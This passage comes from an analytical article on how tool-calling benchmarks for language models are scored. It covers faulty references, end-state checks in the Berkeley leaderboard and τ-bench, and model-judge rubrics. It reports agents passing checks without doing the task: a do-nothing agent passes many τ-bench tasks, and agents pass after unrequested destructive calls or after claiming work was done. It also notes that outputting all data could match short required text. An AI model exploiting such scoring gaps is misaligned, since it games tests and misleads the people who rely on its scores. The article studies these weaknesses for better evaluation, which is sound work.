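| | Responses out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Tree check: right call | 78 |
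| People: right call | 78 |
| Whole program ran successfully | 72 |

The check and the people rejected the same responses, so Cohen's kappa was 1. There were six more correct calls than working programs, which Patil and colleagues attribute to the supporting code, as in the `zip` example. The number of programs that failed despite a correct call is exactly six only if none of the 22 programs with a wrong call ran. A program that loads a real but unsuitable model will often run. If any of the 22 did, more than six programs with a correct call must have failed.

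For calls like these, the result is good evidence that the program can replace a person making the same judgment, but the sample size limits its precision. If the true error rate is *x*, the chance of seeing no errors among *n* verdicts is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% at *x* = 3.8% for the 78 accepted calls and at *x* = 12.7% for the 22 rejected ones, so the data are compatible with one rejection in eight being wrong.

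The comparison also covers only one model, which Patil and colleagues had trained to write calls to these three hubs. They had cleaned the data by hand so that each reference was a single plain call, a function name followed by its arguments. The list of possible answers was closed. People judged only whether the response called the right API, not whether it met the user's need. Since more than 40 models can classify an image, a reviewer who accepted any adequate one might have passed more than 78 responses.

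Most importantly, the perfect agreement was measured for Gorilla's check, which ignores optional arguments and compares short, fixed names such as `densenet121`. It is little evidence of how well the Berkeley checker handles optional fields, dates and free text such as a message to Ana, where most of the false rejections described above arise.

### Errors in the references

A wrong reference makes the check pass incorrect calls and fail correct ones. If the makers of the test had typed 21 instead of 12 as the day of the booking at Luigi's, the check would pass `book_table(restaurant="Luigi's", date="2026-12-21", time="19:00", party_size=4)` and fail every correct booking.

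Ambiguous requests have a milder version of the same effect. A user who asks on Wednesday 9 December 2026 for a table "next Friday" may mean the 11th or the 18th. If the reference lists only the 11th, the check rejects the correct argument, `date="2026-12-18"`, and accepts the wrong one for users who meant the 18th.

People disagree about argument values too. In *PluginEval* (2026), a function-calling benchmark, three reviewers checked a sample of a model judge's verdicts. All three confirmed the 50 verdicts that a call was missing and the 50 that a call was unwanted. Of the 100 verdicts that an argument was wrong, one reviewer confirmed 93, another 92 and the third 88.

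The Berkeley project has corrected its data many times. The notes for version 1.2, which SourceForge (2025) mirrors, list the titles of all changes since version 1.1. Eight titles concern requests or answers in single-turn categories, such as "Live Dataset Fix (Multiple)", and several more mention accepted answers without naming a category. One change corrects "reigion" to "region" in an accepted answer. Before that, a correctly spelt call presumably failed. Other changes fix wrong types in the accepted answers or rephrase unclear Java and JavaScript questions.

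Some tools had an argument named `class`, which is a reserved word in Python. A correct call such as `enrol(student="Ana", class="yoga")` would have caused a syntax error, and the checker would have found no call. The maintainers renamed the argument to `_class`.

The titles don't give the number of requests changed, and nobody seems to have published a count of the faulty single-turn references. The closest figure comes from Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. Three experts read the full record of 200 tasks that one model, MiniMax-M2.7, had attempted in the leaderboard's fourth version, and disagreed with the official verdict on 40 of them (20%). That is an error rate for verdicts, and a faulty reference is only one possible cause. It also combines the tree check with the leaderboard's comparison of system states, and the cases that the audit describes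 in detail are conversations, where *Forethought* (2026) also found valid alternative routes marked as wrong. (*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* attributes the 20% to a model judge, but the audit lists no model judge for this benchmark.)

Other benchmarks give a rough idea of how many references can be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues corrected 14% of the references in ConFETTI. *SALUS* (2026) examined BIRD, a benchmark in which models translate questions into database queries, and found errors in 68 of 200 randomly chosen items (34%). BIRD's makers released an update in November 2025 that changed 21 of the 68 and left 47 unchanged. Database queries are usually more complicated than single tool calls, so the Berkeley benchmark's error rate is probably lower than BIRD's. As the 47 unchanged items show, a long list of corrections doesn't prove that the remaining references are right.

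Corrections also don't reach everyone. Until February 2026, Inspect Evals took the Berkeley data from a copy on Hugging Face that lacked the updates. Anyone who publishes a score should therefore name the version of the data. This is easy with the Berkeley package because Gorilla puts the date in its version numbers, such as 2026.3.23.

### Why faulty references matter more as scores rise

Suppose that 4% of a benchmark's references are faulty. (The figure is only for illustration, as the true rate for the leaderboard's single calls is unknown.) Let *s* be a model's measured score, *f* the share of faulty items and *q* the share of the faulty items that the model passes. Its score on the sound items is then

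*c* = (*s* − *f* × *q*) / (1 − *f*).

The value of *q* is unknown, so each measured score is compatible with a range of scores on the sound items:

| Measured score | If the model passes no faulty items | If it passes all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 96.9% | 92.7% |
| 95% | 99.0% | 94.8% |

In the extreme case, the model at 93% passes none of the faulty items and the model at 95% passes all of them, so the lower-ranked model is two points better. For the faulty items, which make up 4% of the test, to account for the whole two-point lead, the second model's pass rate on them must be 50 percentage points higher than the first's, since 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. Random typing errors are unlikely to produce such a large difference. Systematic faults could, for instance if the references leave out optional arguments that only one of the models tends to fill in, and so could one model having been trained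 on the answers.

A 4% rate of faulty references matters little at lower scores. On 100 requests, faulty references can explain at most 4 of the 40 failures of a model that scores 60%, but they may explain 4 of the 5 failures of a model that scores 95%. If every faulty reference rejects the right answer, a perfect model would score 96%, and a model that scores higher must be matching some of the faulty references. Adding requests reduces the uncertainty due to chance, but it doesn't reduce the error from faulty references if the new ones are faulty at the same rate.

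In 2025, Patil and colleagues wrote that the best models "excel" at single-turn calls. More recent scores leave more room for improvement than that suggests. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* tested 14 models released up to July 2026 on its sample of 309 single-turn requests. These are six of them, with 95% confidence intervals for the JSON scores:

| | Calls as JSON | Calls in a script |
|---|---|---|
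| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% ± 3.8 | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% ± 4.0 | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% ± 4.0 | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% ± 4.3 | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% ± 4.5 | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2% ± 5.0 | 82.8% |

With JSON, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by five requests. If 4% of the 309 references were faulty, about twelve requests would be affected, so the order of these two models means very little, even before accounting for chance.

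GPT-4o passes 30 more requests than GPT-5.6-Sol, a gap too large for twelve faulty references to explain. Yet GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GPT-5.6-Sol scores more than ten points higher when it writes the calls in a script, so it can evidently handle many of the requests that it fails in JSON. Perhaps in JSON it fills in optional fields or words its values differently, which this scorer would reject. Settling that would require reading the 86 failed calls, which would take an afternoon or two.

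### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to lengthen the lists of accepted values. This keeps the check deterministic and easy to explain, but people have to do the work. Vaghasiya and colleagues needed 10.8 minutes of expert time per task. At that rate, 1,000 requests would take 180 hours, though single calls should go faster than conversations. Reading only the rejected calls takes less time but finds only false rejections, so every correction raises a model's score. It also favours the models whose failures the reviewers happened to read, because the values those models tend to use are added to the lists.

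Longer lists can create false acceptances as well. A distance of 5 kilometres is also 5,000 metres, so a careful reviewer might allow both:

`{"plan_run": {"distance": [5, 5000], "unit": ["km", "m"]}}`

If the answer key allows both 5 km and 5000 m, the checker also accepts `plan_run(distance=5000, unit="km")`, because it compares each argument separately. Checking arguments that depend on each other requires a list of complete alternative calls, which the Berkeley format doesn't provide.

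Dates and numbers are better handled by rules than by lists. A scorer with typed normalisation first decides what kind of value an argument holds and then compares accordingly:

```
date        -> convert both to year, month, day; compare
number      -> compare within a stated tolerance
identifier  -> compare exactly, with capitals and punctuation
other text  -> accepted values, or a comparison of meaning
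```

With these rules, "12 December 2026" matches "2026-12-12", 1.78 metres matches 1.778 with a 1% tolerance, and `finalReport.pdf` no longer matches `final_report.pdf`. The dose of 15 mg fails if the scorer separates the number from its unit.

Converting formats before comparing values requires someone to assign a type to every argument, since a schema often describes dates, file names and messages alike as text. Some values remain ambiguous, such as "03/04/2026", which is 3 April in London and 4 March in New York. The scorer can also accept formats that the tool rejects. If a booking tool accepts only year-month-day, a call with "12 December 2026" gives the right day but will fail. Whether it should pass depends on whether the test defines "correct" as giving the right value or making a call that works. A safe compromise is to convert formats only where the schema doesn't prescribe one.

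When a call includes an argument that the reference lacks, a scorer can check the schema before rejecting it. In the easy case, the call sets an optional argument to its documented default, such as `units="metric"` for the weather in Oslo, and the scorer can ignore it. The scorer can also treat `null` as an omission if the tool does. This takes a few lines of code if the schema states the defaults in a fixed field. Many schemas mention them only in the description, if at all, and then a person has to copy them out.

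Accepting extra arguments that differ from their defaults is riskier. A rule that accepts any optional argument in the schema would pass `notes="birthday"`, which the user mentioned, but also `notes="nut allergy"`, which the user didn't. Some optional arguments also trigger further actions, such as `charge_deposit=True`. A reasonable compromise is to accept defaults automatically and send other extra arguments to a human reviewer, though the check is then no longer fully automatic.

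Free text has to be compared by meaning, using a model that either measures similarity or judges whether two texts say the same thing. Using this comparison only for fields such as `notes` and `text` limits the errors it can introduce, because the date, amount and recipient still have to match exactly. *From Text to Voice* scores conversations in roughly this way, although it compares all text values by meaning. Comparing by meaning makes the check less reproducible and adds a threshold or prompt that someone has to tune. Such a model may rate "nut allergy" and "no nut allergy" as very similar, so the threshold needs testing on human-labelled pairs, including pairs with opposite meanings.

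## Scoring several calls: order, alternative routes and end states

Many requests need a series of calls. Comparison with a single reference rejects more correct behaviour for a series than for one call, because a series can differ from the reference in more ways and still give the user the right result. A model can swap two steps that don't depend on each other, use another tool that returns the same information, or make a call that fails and then repair it.

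### Order and dependencies

Suppose that a hotel guest asks for a taxi to Luigi's. The assistant has to look up two addresses and pass both to a third call:

```
get_hotel_address()                --> pickup      --\

book_taxi(pickup, destination)
get_restaurant_address("Luigi's")  --> destination --/
```

This is a small dependency graph, in which an arrow means that a later call needs the output of an earlier one. The reference happens to list the hotel first, but the two lookups can come in either order. Three ways of scoring give these results:

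| Sequence | Same position | Set of tools | Order constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel, restaurant, taxi (reference) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Restaurant, hotel, taxi | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Hotel, taxi, restaurant | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 |

The second sequence is as good as the reference, but the third is a mistake because it books the taxi before the model has looked up the destination. Both score 1 of 3 when calls are compared by position, and full marks when they are compared as a set. Only the order constraints, which require each lookup to come before the booking, distinguish the harmless swap from the mistake.

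Someone has to write those constraints down. *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (2026) derives some of them from data dependencies like the arrows above. Other constraints don't come from data dependencies. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026), a study of the Berkeley leaderboard's conversations, describes a simulated car whose engine won't start while a door is unlocked, even though the call that locks the door passes no value to the call that starts the engine.

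The score also depends on the choice of graph. *GRAFT* (2026), which trains models to plan sequences of tools, reports the share of consecutive call pairs that are connected by an arrow in its tool graph. On a graph with only the two arrows above, the taxi reference itself would score 1 of 2, because no arrow connects the two lookups. A graph for this measure therefore needs an arrow from each call to every call that may come next, as well as arrows for the true dependencies.

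Order constraints don't cover arguments or repetition, so booking a taxi to the wrong address or booking two taxis would still satisfy them. A scorer that uses them must therefore also compare each call. Agarwal and colleagues make their tree check sensitive to order for one dataset, in which each turn is an ordered series of calls that change the system.

Scoring also needs to allow for models that correct their mistakes. *M^3-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that work with images and text, matches calls to reference calls even if they occur at different steps. If a model looks up the wrong restaurant and then the right one, the later call still earns credit. But the benchmark only matches calls to the same tool, so a model that found Luigi's address with a map search instead of the reference tool would lose the point.

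### The end-state check in the Berkeley leaderboard

An end-state check avoids most of these problems by running the calls and comparing the resulting state of the system with the expected state. The Berkeley leaderboard began scoring its conversations this way in its third version and still does in its fourth. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes the procedure in detail, based on the code of the March 2026 release.

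The test has four categories of 200 conversations each, set in eight simulated services such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. The user's lines are a fixed script, and the reference lists the calls for each turn. The checker keeps two copies of the services, one for the model and one for the reference:

```
for each user turn:
    run the model's calls on the model's copy
    run the reference calls on the reference copy
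    reference has calls, model has none           -> fail
    reference has no calls                        -> skip to next turn
    a public attribute differs between the copies -> fail
    a result of the reference calls is missing
        from the model's results so far           -> fail
all turns passed                                  -> pass
```

The state-based part compares attributes. It checks the files and their contents in a file system, and the orders in a trading account.

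The last test, the response-based part, checks calls that only read data. In the basic category, 532 of the 1,142 reference calls change nothing. Looking up a share price, for example, leaves the state the same, so the checker looks for the price among the results returned by the model's calls. The results can come in any order, and a result from an earlier turn counts.

In the taxi example, the swapped sequence would pass both parts. A model that makes a failed call and then the right one would also pass, if it does so before the turn ends. Correcting the call in the next turn is too late, because every turn has to pass. Extra lookups are not penalised, and an extra write fails only if it leaves the state different from the reference. *Critical-State RL* (2026) describes the same pattern in its own use of the evaluator, which penalised extra writes but not extra reads.

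The check is still strict in some respects. The response-based part requires the reference's results, so it can reject a different tool that returns the same facts in another form. The state-based part compares text exactly, so free text is again a problem when a task involves a message, a post or a support ticket. Liu and Han found conversations that failed because the model wrote "32.0 PSI" for a tyre's pressure where the reference had "32 PSI".

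Vaghasiya and colleagues looked at 50 conversations in the basic category, 25 of which the checker had marked as failures. In 20 of those the state differed, and in 5 the model had made no call when the reference had one. Some of the state differences were real failures, such as a missing action. Others involved punctuation or fields unrelated to the request.

Faulty references affect both this check and the tree check. Liu and Han confirmed 31 bad items among the 800. In one, the user asks for a file's text to be posted verbatim, but the reference post drops the quotation marks. The four categories are variations on the same 200 scenarios, so one fault can appear in several categories. Scenario 4, for example, is faulty in all four. The true number of bad items may well be higher than 31, since Liu and Han took most of their candidates from items that every strong model had failed.

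### τ-bench and its goal database

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench* (the Greek letter tau), test customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer and follows hidden instructions. The agent talks to this customer, reads the company's policy and calls tools that look up or change records in a database. When the customer ends the conversation, the scorer computes

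*r* = *r*_action × *r*_output.

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the reference actions produce, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of text. The scorer multiplies the two, so a conversation passes only if both are 1.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If only one of the two is possible, she wants the one that saves more money, but she asks to hear both amounts. The agent passes if it returns the water bottle, makes no other change to the database, and includes "54.04" and "41.64" in its messages. It can find the amounts by any method and in any order.

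The Berkeley checker compares states after every turn, whereas τ-bench compares them only at the end of the conversation. An agent in τ-bench can therefore correct a mistake much later, as long as the tools allow it. τ-bench's simulated customer can also answer questions, which a fixed script can't.

Comparing whole databases works only if each task has a single correct outcome. If the customer didn't care which card received the refund, an agent could choose either card, but the scorer would reject one of them. Yao and colleagues rewrote the customers' instructions until they saw no ambiguity left, and ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo to find the ones it rarely or never solved. But according to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, the original has unsolvable tasks and tasks without a fixed correct outcome even after revisions.

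### What the end state doesn't show

An end-state check examines only the final state, so it accepts equivalent routes but also misses harm done along the way. Kovalenko and Redchych give the example of a model that deletes a file and creates it again. The final state is right, although in a real system the file's history might be gone. An agent might also send a message to the wrong person and then delete it, restoring the old state after the recipient has read the message.

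To measure this, Kovalenko and Redchych labelled 24 of the 128 functions in the Berkeley conversations as destructive, meaning that they delete or overwrite data, reach other people, move money or act on the physical world. They then replayed recorded conversations and failed any that contained a destructive call beyond those in the reference, or that repeated a write whose repetition has a further effect. On the basic category, two models changed places:

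| | Official score | After the extra rules | Unrequested destructive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0% | 62.5% | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 17 |

For Llama-xLAM-2-8B, 29 of the 200 conversations had passed the official check despite at least one unrequested destructive call. Some of those calls may have been harmless, because "unrequested" here means "absent from the reference". If the reference moves a file and a model instead copies it and deletes the original, the deletion counts as unrequested even though the result is the same. The new rule thus brings back some of the dependence on one route that the end-state check had removed. The counts also vary with the definition of "destructive". Claude Haiku 5.5 made 70 unrequested destructive calls by one annotator's labels and 201 by the final labels, which included every function that any of the four annotators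 had marked. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

Checks of the end state can miss errors because they don't compare every part of the state. The Berkeley checker skips private attributes, including the file system's current folder, so it misses a move to the wrong folder unless a later call exposes it. These checks can also miss violations of company policy. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent in τ-bench can pass after returning an order without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the shop's policy requires.

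A pure database comparison is weakest on tasks that should leave the state unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) tested τ-bench with an agent that does nothing. The agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. Many of the airline tasks require the agent to refuse something, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The comparison can't distinguish a correct refusal from doing nothing, because both leave the database unchanged. Checking for required text in the agent's reply helps only if that text is specific. If it is as short as "4", an agent could pass by outputting all the data it can find.

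Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a similar case from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A customer asked to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human colleague without returning anything. The task passed because the database was expected to stay unchanged. This was one of three false acceptances among 112 tasks, and there were also eight false rejections.

The Berkeley check is better protected, since a turn with no call fails if the reference has one, and the response-based part requires the right lookups. But it compares the tools' outputs and doesn't check the model's reply to the user, so a model that looks up a share price of $457 and writes $547 in its reply would pass.

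### The Forethought review of rejected conversations

The 2026 paper *Forethought* is the largest attempt to find out how many of the Berkeley check's rejections are wrong. It presents a system that breaks a request into small steps, checks each one, and gives the resulting trace to an ordinary language model. Three expert annotators spent about 89 hours in total reviewing conversations from the fourth version's basic category that the automatic scorer had marked as failed. They reviewed the paper's own system and its competitors in the same way.

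The rule allowed a failed output to count as correct on any of three grounds: it reached the same scored state by a valid alternative path, it differed only in surface formatting, or it performed setup that the reference had left out. An output that took an unrequested action with real side effects remained a failure, even if the user would have seen a similar result. These are four of the outputs that the annotators reclassified:

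| Request | Reference | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| Book a flight from Los Angeles to New York | Uses the codes LAX and JFK directly | Looked up both codes and logged in before booking |
| Post the names of two files with a hashtag | One post | Checked the login status, then posted |
| Find files with "draft" in a folder | Searches the folder by name | Opened the folder and searched there |
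| Find a recent support ticket | Fetches ticket 1 | Fetched all of the user's tickets |

The paper attributes the rejections to a scorer that requires exact call sequences. That doesn't fit the code as Kovalenko and Redchych describe it, where the order test is switched off and extra reads aren't penalized. Checking the login status can't have failed the second conversation by itself, so the wording of the post is a more likely cause. The two lookups in the flight example were harmless too. Logging in is different because it sets attributes of the simulated service, so a login that isn't in the reference can leave the two copies in different states. The ticket example probably failed the response-based part, since a list of tickets isn't the same result as one ticket. The outputs may still deserve to pass, but that would require ignoring login attributes and accepting equivalent results.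 Relaxing the order of calls wouldn't help, because the scorer already ignores it.

The review raised every system's score, though by very different amounts:

| | Automatic score | After review | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 77.0% | 85.5% | +8.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | 62.0% | 73.0% | +11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with Forethought | 73.0% | 91.5% | +18.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 alone | 70.0% | 75.0% | +5.0 |
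| Kimi K2.6 with Forethought | 70.5% | 89.0% | +18.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b alone | 61.0% | 69.5% | +8.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b with Forethought | 64.0% | 90.0% | +26.0 |

Under the automatic score, Haiku with Forethought trails Opus by 4 points, but after the review it leads by 6. With Kimi, Forethought's advantage grows from half a point to 14 points. The paper compares five models with and without Forethought, and for each model, the version with Forethought gained more from the review.

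The annotators overturned 52 of 72 failures for gpt-oss-120b with Forethought, but 10 of 60 for Kimi alone. There are two explanations for this gap, and the published figures can't distinguish between them. Forethought checks prerequisites before it acts, so it may well log in and look up codes more often than a plain model does, and the automatic scorer would then penalise it unfairly more often. Alternatively, the annotators may have been more generous to the system they knew.

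The paper acknowledges the second possibility. It says that it doesn't claim the annotators were independent of the system's development, and that nobody has independently audited the corrected labels. It also doesn't report how many corrections of each type each system received. For these reasons it treats the automatic scores as its main result, and they are also the better basis for comparing Forethought with its competitors.

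The 89 hours raise another doubt. The 20 systems in the paper's main results failed about 1,740 conversations in total, which leaves about three minutes to review each. Vaghasiya and colleagues, whose audit shares three authors with the Forethought paper, also report 89 hours, but for 496 tasks from four benchmarks, or 10.8 minutes each. Either the review of failures was much quicker than the audit, or the total in one paper was taken from the other.

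The annotators read only failures, so the review does not measure false acceptances. It is still useful evidence that the check rejects valid work, because the plain models gained between 5 and 18.5 points. The annotators might have favoured their own system, but they had no obvious reason to be generous to its competitors.

### Replies that someone has to read

**Answers in words.** When the user wants information, the result is a sentence, and the database doesn't show whether it is right. If the answer is an exact amount, the scorer can search the reply for required text, as long as that text is correct. In another τ²-bench task, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent added $402 and $306 and correctly answered $708. The scorer marked the reply wrong because the required text was "1628", a total that included the cancelled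 flights. Explanations and recommendations can't be checked against a short string, so a person or a model has to read them.

**Clarifying questions.** Two of the four Berkeley categories are meant to test whether a model detects that something is missing. In one, the user leaves out a necessary value, and in the other, a necessary function is unavailable. The model should ask for the value or say that it can't do the task, and the next turn supplies what was missing. The reference has no calls for the incomplete turn, so the checker skips it. The maintainers added a check for such turns in October 2024 but removed it eight days later, choosing to test only whether the model succeeds once the missing value or function is supplied.

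In an example from Liu and Han, a user asked to buy 100 shares at $150 without naming the company. GPT-5.4, which had been given an added instruction not to ask questions, tried to buy a stock called "PROM". The simulator rejected the symbol, so the state didn't change and the conversation passed despite the mistaken call.

Liu and Han's alternative, which needs no judge, uses 223 incomplete requests for which the benchmark also has a complete version. In each complete version, the reference changes something in the simulated world. They measured how often a model attempts such a change when the request is complete, and how often it holds back when something is missing, then averaged the two rates. A model that always acts would average 50%, as would one that never acts. GPT-5.4 acted on 83.4% of the complete requests and held back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones, for an average of 80.7%,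 the best of seven models. Its official score on the same incomplete requests was 32.7%, the second lowest.

This measure shows whether the model refrained from making a call, but not whether its reply was sensible. Liu and Han had a language model read the replies, and it classified 86.5% as asking for the missing value or reporting the missing function. Another 5% were worded as if the task were done or the value known. *RealControlBench* (2026) makes this kind of reading part of the score. It keeps the Berkeley checks and has a small model, Qwen3-8B, judge the reply at the incomplete turn. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) likewise combines a comparison of states with model judges.

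A model can also lose points by asking the user a question, because the scripted user never answers and a turn without a call fails if the reference has one. Kovalenko and Redchych tried a scripted user that replies to questions with yes, no or the original request. Claude Haiku 5.5's average score rose from 49.1% to 53.5%. The other models gained little or nothing, some because they hardly ever ask and others because they don't reliably act on the answer.

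**Refusals.** In one Berkeley conversation, the user pastes in a password and GPT-5.4 declines to use it. The reference calls log in with that password and post a message, so the refusal is scored as a failure. Some companies would want the refusal and others would want the post, and comparing end states doesn't show which is right. Even when refusing is clearly correct, as with the non-refundable airline ticket, someone has to read the reply to tell whether the agent gave the customer the right reason or just stopped responding.

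## How a model grades a predicted solution

A model judge replies to a prompt, and an ordinary program extracts a score from the reply. Benchmark designers choose what goes into the prompt, what the judge should count as correct, and what to do when the reply contains no usable verdict. These choices differ so much that two benchmarks with graders described as "GPT-4 as a judge" can measure different things.

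### Three tasks called "GPT-4 as a judge"

| Task | What the judge sees besides the request and the prediction | Question for the booking at Luigi's |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference | The recorded call | Does this call do the same as the recorded one? |
| Judgement without a reference | At most the tool's documentation | Would this call do what the user asked? |
| Choice between two solutions | A second prediction | Which of these two is better? |

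The judge's easiest task is comparing a predicted solution with a reference, because the reference already supplies the answer. But a judge that relies on the reference will repeat any mistake in it, as a tree check does.

Without a reference solution, the judge has to work out the right call itself. This is simple for a booking whose date and time are in the request, but much harder for a chain of ten calls, where the judge may be no better at the task than the model it grades.

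When a model picks the better of two solutions, its choice doesn't show whether either one is good. If one solution books a table for the wrong day and the other books a table for the wrong number of people, both are useless, but the model still picks one. This task suits a developer who has two versions of a model and wants to know which to keep.

### What the judge sees

The judge's prompt has to include the request and the predicted calls, and nearly always the schemas too. Only the schemas show that `party_size` takes a whole number, which determines the grade for B, and that the tool has a field for notes, which matters for D. If a request contains "next Friday", the prompt also has to include the date of the request.

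When the prediction includes a reply to the user, the judge should see what the tools returned. Tang and colleagues give an example from the model they trained for *ToolAlpaca*. A user driving from New York to Los Angeles asks about the weather in Chicago, Denver and Las Vegas. The model sends all the city names in one query and gets back the weather for a Denver in the state of New York. It then reports mist and 17°C for Denver as if it were the city on the route. The reply reads well, and only the region and coordinates in the tool's output reveal the mistake.

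In another sample, a user asks for the average exchange rate for July. The model looks up the rate for 1 July and calls it the average. A judge can catch this error by comparing the arguments with the wording of the reply.

The prompt should leave out the name of the tested model, since a judge may favour its own family's output.

### Rubrics and scales

A rubric is the set of rules that the judge should apply. If the prompt only asks whether the call is "correct", the judge relies on whatever it learned about that word in training, and nobody can tell which of the three meanings of "correct" it used.

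Some rubrics use a single verdict, and others split the grade into parts. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), a study of how reliably judges grade tool calls, uses four scores: choice of tools, structure of the arguments, order of the calls, and coverage of the request. Each score is 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge writes a one-sentence reason for each score, adds an overall assessment, and returns everything as one JSON object.

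Their study also has a rule-based scorer for the same four aspects, and its formulas show how much depends on the definition of each part. For the structure of the arguments, a call gets 1 if it has exactly the argument names in the reference, 0.5 if it has those and some extra ones, and 0 if any is missing. The formula ignores the values. Tools count as a set, so repetition doesn't matter, and the order score looks only at as many positions as the reference has calls. Applied to the six bookings, the rules give:

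| | Tools | Arguments | Order | Coverage | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, E, F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| D: birthday note added | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

The booking with the wrong date and the double booking both get full marks, and only the booking with the harmless note loses any. Verma and colleagues designed these scores for the structure of long workflows, where picking the right tools is most of the difficulty. But they also use the scores as the standard for the model judges, so a judge that marks E down for its date agrees less with that standard.

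Finer scales suit answers in words better than calls. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies when models should use a tool at all and grades only their final answers. For 314 short factual questions, made by splitting up the Berkeley leaderboard's web-search questions, a judge compares each answer with a known one. For open-ended questions, the judge extracts and checks the individual claims, then rates completeness and relevance from 1 to 5.

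For one group of tasks, *UniACE* converts ratings on a five-point scale to a percentage by dividing the average rating by 5, so the worst possible solution scores 20%. Llama-3.1-70B's score of 38.4% on bargaining tasks therefore means that its average rating was 1.9 out of 5, though a reader might think that it succeeded in more than a third of them.

### Verdicts and unreadable replies

Most current prompts ask for the verdict in JSON so that a program can find it. The order of the fields may matter because a language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the score can't influence it and may only justify it. *UniACE* puts the score before the explanation in its prompt for database tasks but asks for the reasoning first in its prompt for knowledge-graph tasks. The effect may be small, since Verma and colleagues found that asking judges to reason step by step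 changed their agreement with the rule-based scorer by at most 0.3 percentage points.

Some replies won't contain a readable verdict. The judge may run out of space, wrap its JSON in formatting marks, or write "partly correct" when the prompt allows only yes or no. This is the extraction problem of the tree check again, except that now the grader is the one with bad formatting. Suppose that a judge grades 100 predictions and the program finds 72 passes, 22 failures and 6 unreadable replies:

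| Treatment of the six | Score |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 72 / 100 = 72.0% |
| Leave out | 72 / 94 = 76.6% |
| Count as passes | 78 / 100 = 78.0% |

The six-point range is larger than many gaps between models. It is best to strip the formatting marks, ask the judge again, and publish the number of replies that remain unreadable. Long and confused solutions probably produce more unreadable replies, so leaving those replies out would help a weak model.

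Someone has to decide what value to give a verdict of "unsure", just as with an unreadable verdict. Repeating the judgement and taking a majority vote helps with both. If each vote were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three would be right 89.6% of the time and a majority of five 94.2%. But votes from one model aren't independent. A judge that misreads a date because of how the prompt shows it will tend to misread it every time, so voting reduces random errors but not systematic ones.

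### ToolAlpaca: grading against a human answer

Tang and colleagues had people write a standard answer for each of 214 test requests, 100 for simulated tools and 114 for real services. Their prompt for GPT-4 has this structure:

```
guidelines for grading
documentation of the tool
the user's instruction
standard answer    (function names and arguments only)
solution           (calls, tool outputs, final reply)

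GPT-4 then writes:
    an analysis
    process correct?          Yes / No / Uncertain
    final response correct?   Yes / No / Uncertain
```

The solution's process must contain every step of the standard answer, and the necessary arguments must match. Arguments that the instruction doesn't mention may differ. Extra calls are acceptable if they respond to something a tool returned, such as an error that requires a retry or an output so long that the model has to read it from a file. Calls to unrelated functions are not acceptable. GPT-4 decides whether the final response sums up the calls accurately and answers the user reasonably. A solution counts as correct overall only if both its process and its final response are correct.

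These guidelines are less strict than a tree check about values and retries, but they still allow only one route, because the solution must include every step of the standard answer. Tang and colleagues describe the process score as covering redundant actions, but the prompt forbids only calls to *unrelated* functions. The second booking in F is redundant but not unrelated, so GPT-4 has no clear instruction about it. The guidelines also don't cover an extra argument with content taken from the request, like the birthday note in D.

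Separate verdicts on process and response show where a model fails. On the 114 requests for real services, GPT-4 accepted the smaller ToolAlpaca model's process in 63.2% of cases, its response in 57.9% and both in 55.3%. In about nine cases, the model made acceptable calls but got the response wrong. Vicuna-13B, which was not trained on tools, shows the opposite pattern on the simulated tools. GPT-4 accepted 31 of its 100 responses but rejected the calls behind 15 of them, so grading only the response would have nearly doubled Vicuna's score, from 16 to 31.

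### ToolEval: pass rate and win rate

Qin and colleagues tested models on more than 16,000 live services from the marketplace RapidAPI. The services changed over time, so a recorded solution would soon have been out of date. Their evaluator, ToolEval, therefore gave ChatGPT rules in place of a reference. A tested model could end its attempt either with a final answer or by giving up, and the rules for the pass rate depend on which it chose:

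| | Model answers | Model gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable, and the tools returned useful information | Pass if the answer fully resolves the request, fail if it doesn't | Fail |
| Solvable, but the tools returned nothing useful | Pass if the model tried every tool | Pass if it tried them all, fail if only a few |
| Unsolvable | Pass for a refusal or a real solution, fail for an invented one | Pass |

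ChatGPT could also answer "unsure" when the text of a final answer didn't settle the matter. It graded each solution at least four times, and the majority decided. (Four votes can split evenly, so an odd number is safer.)

A solution can pass under these rules even if the user didn't get what they wanted. For example, the assistant passes if the booking service is down and it apologises after trying everything. That is fair to the model, but it makes the pass rate a poor estimate of how often users would be satisfied.

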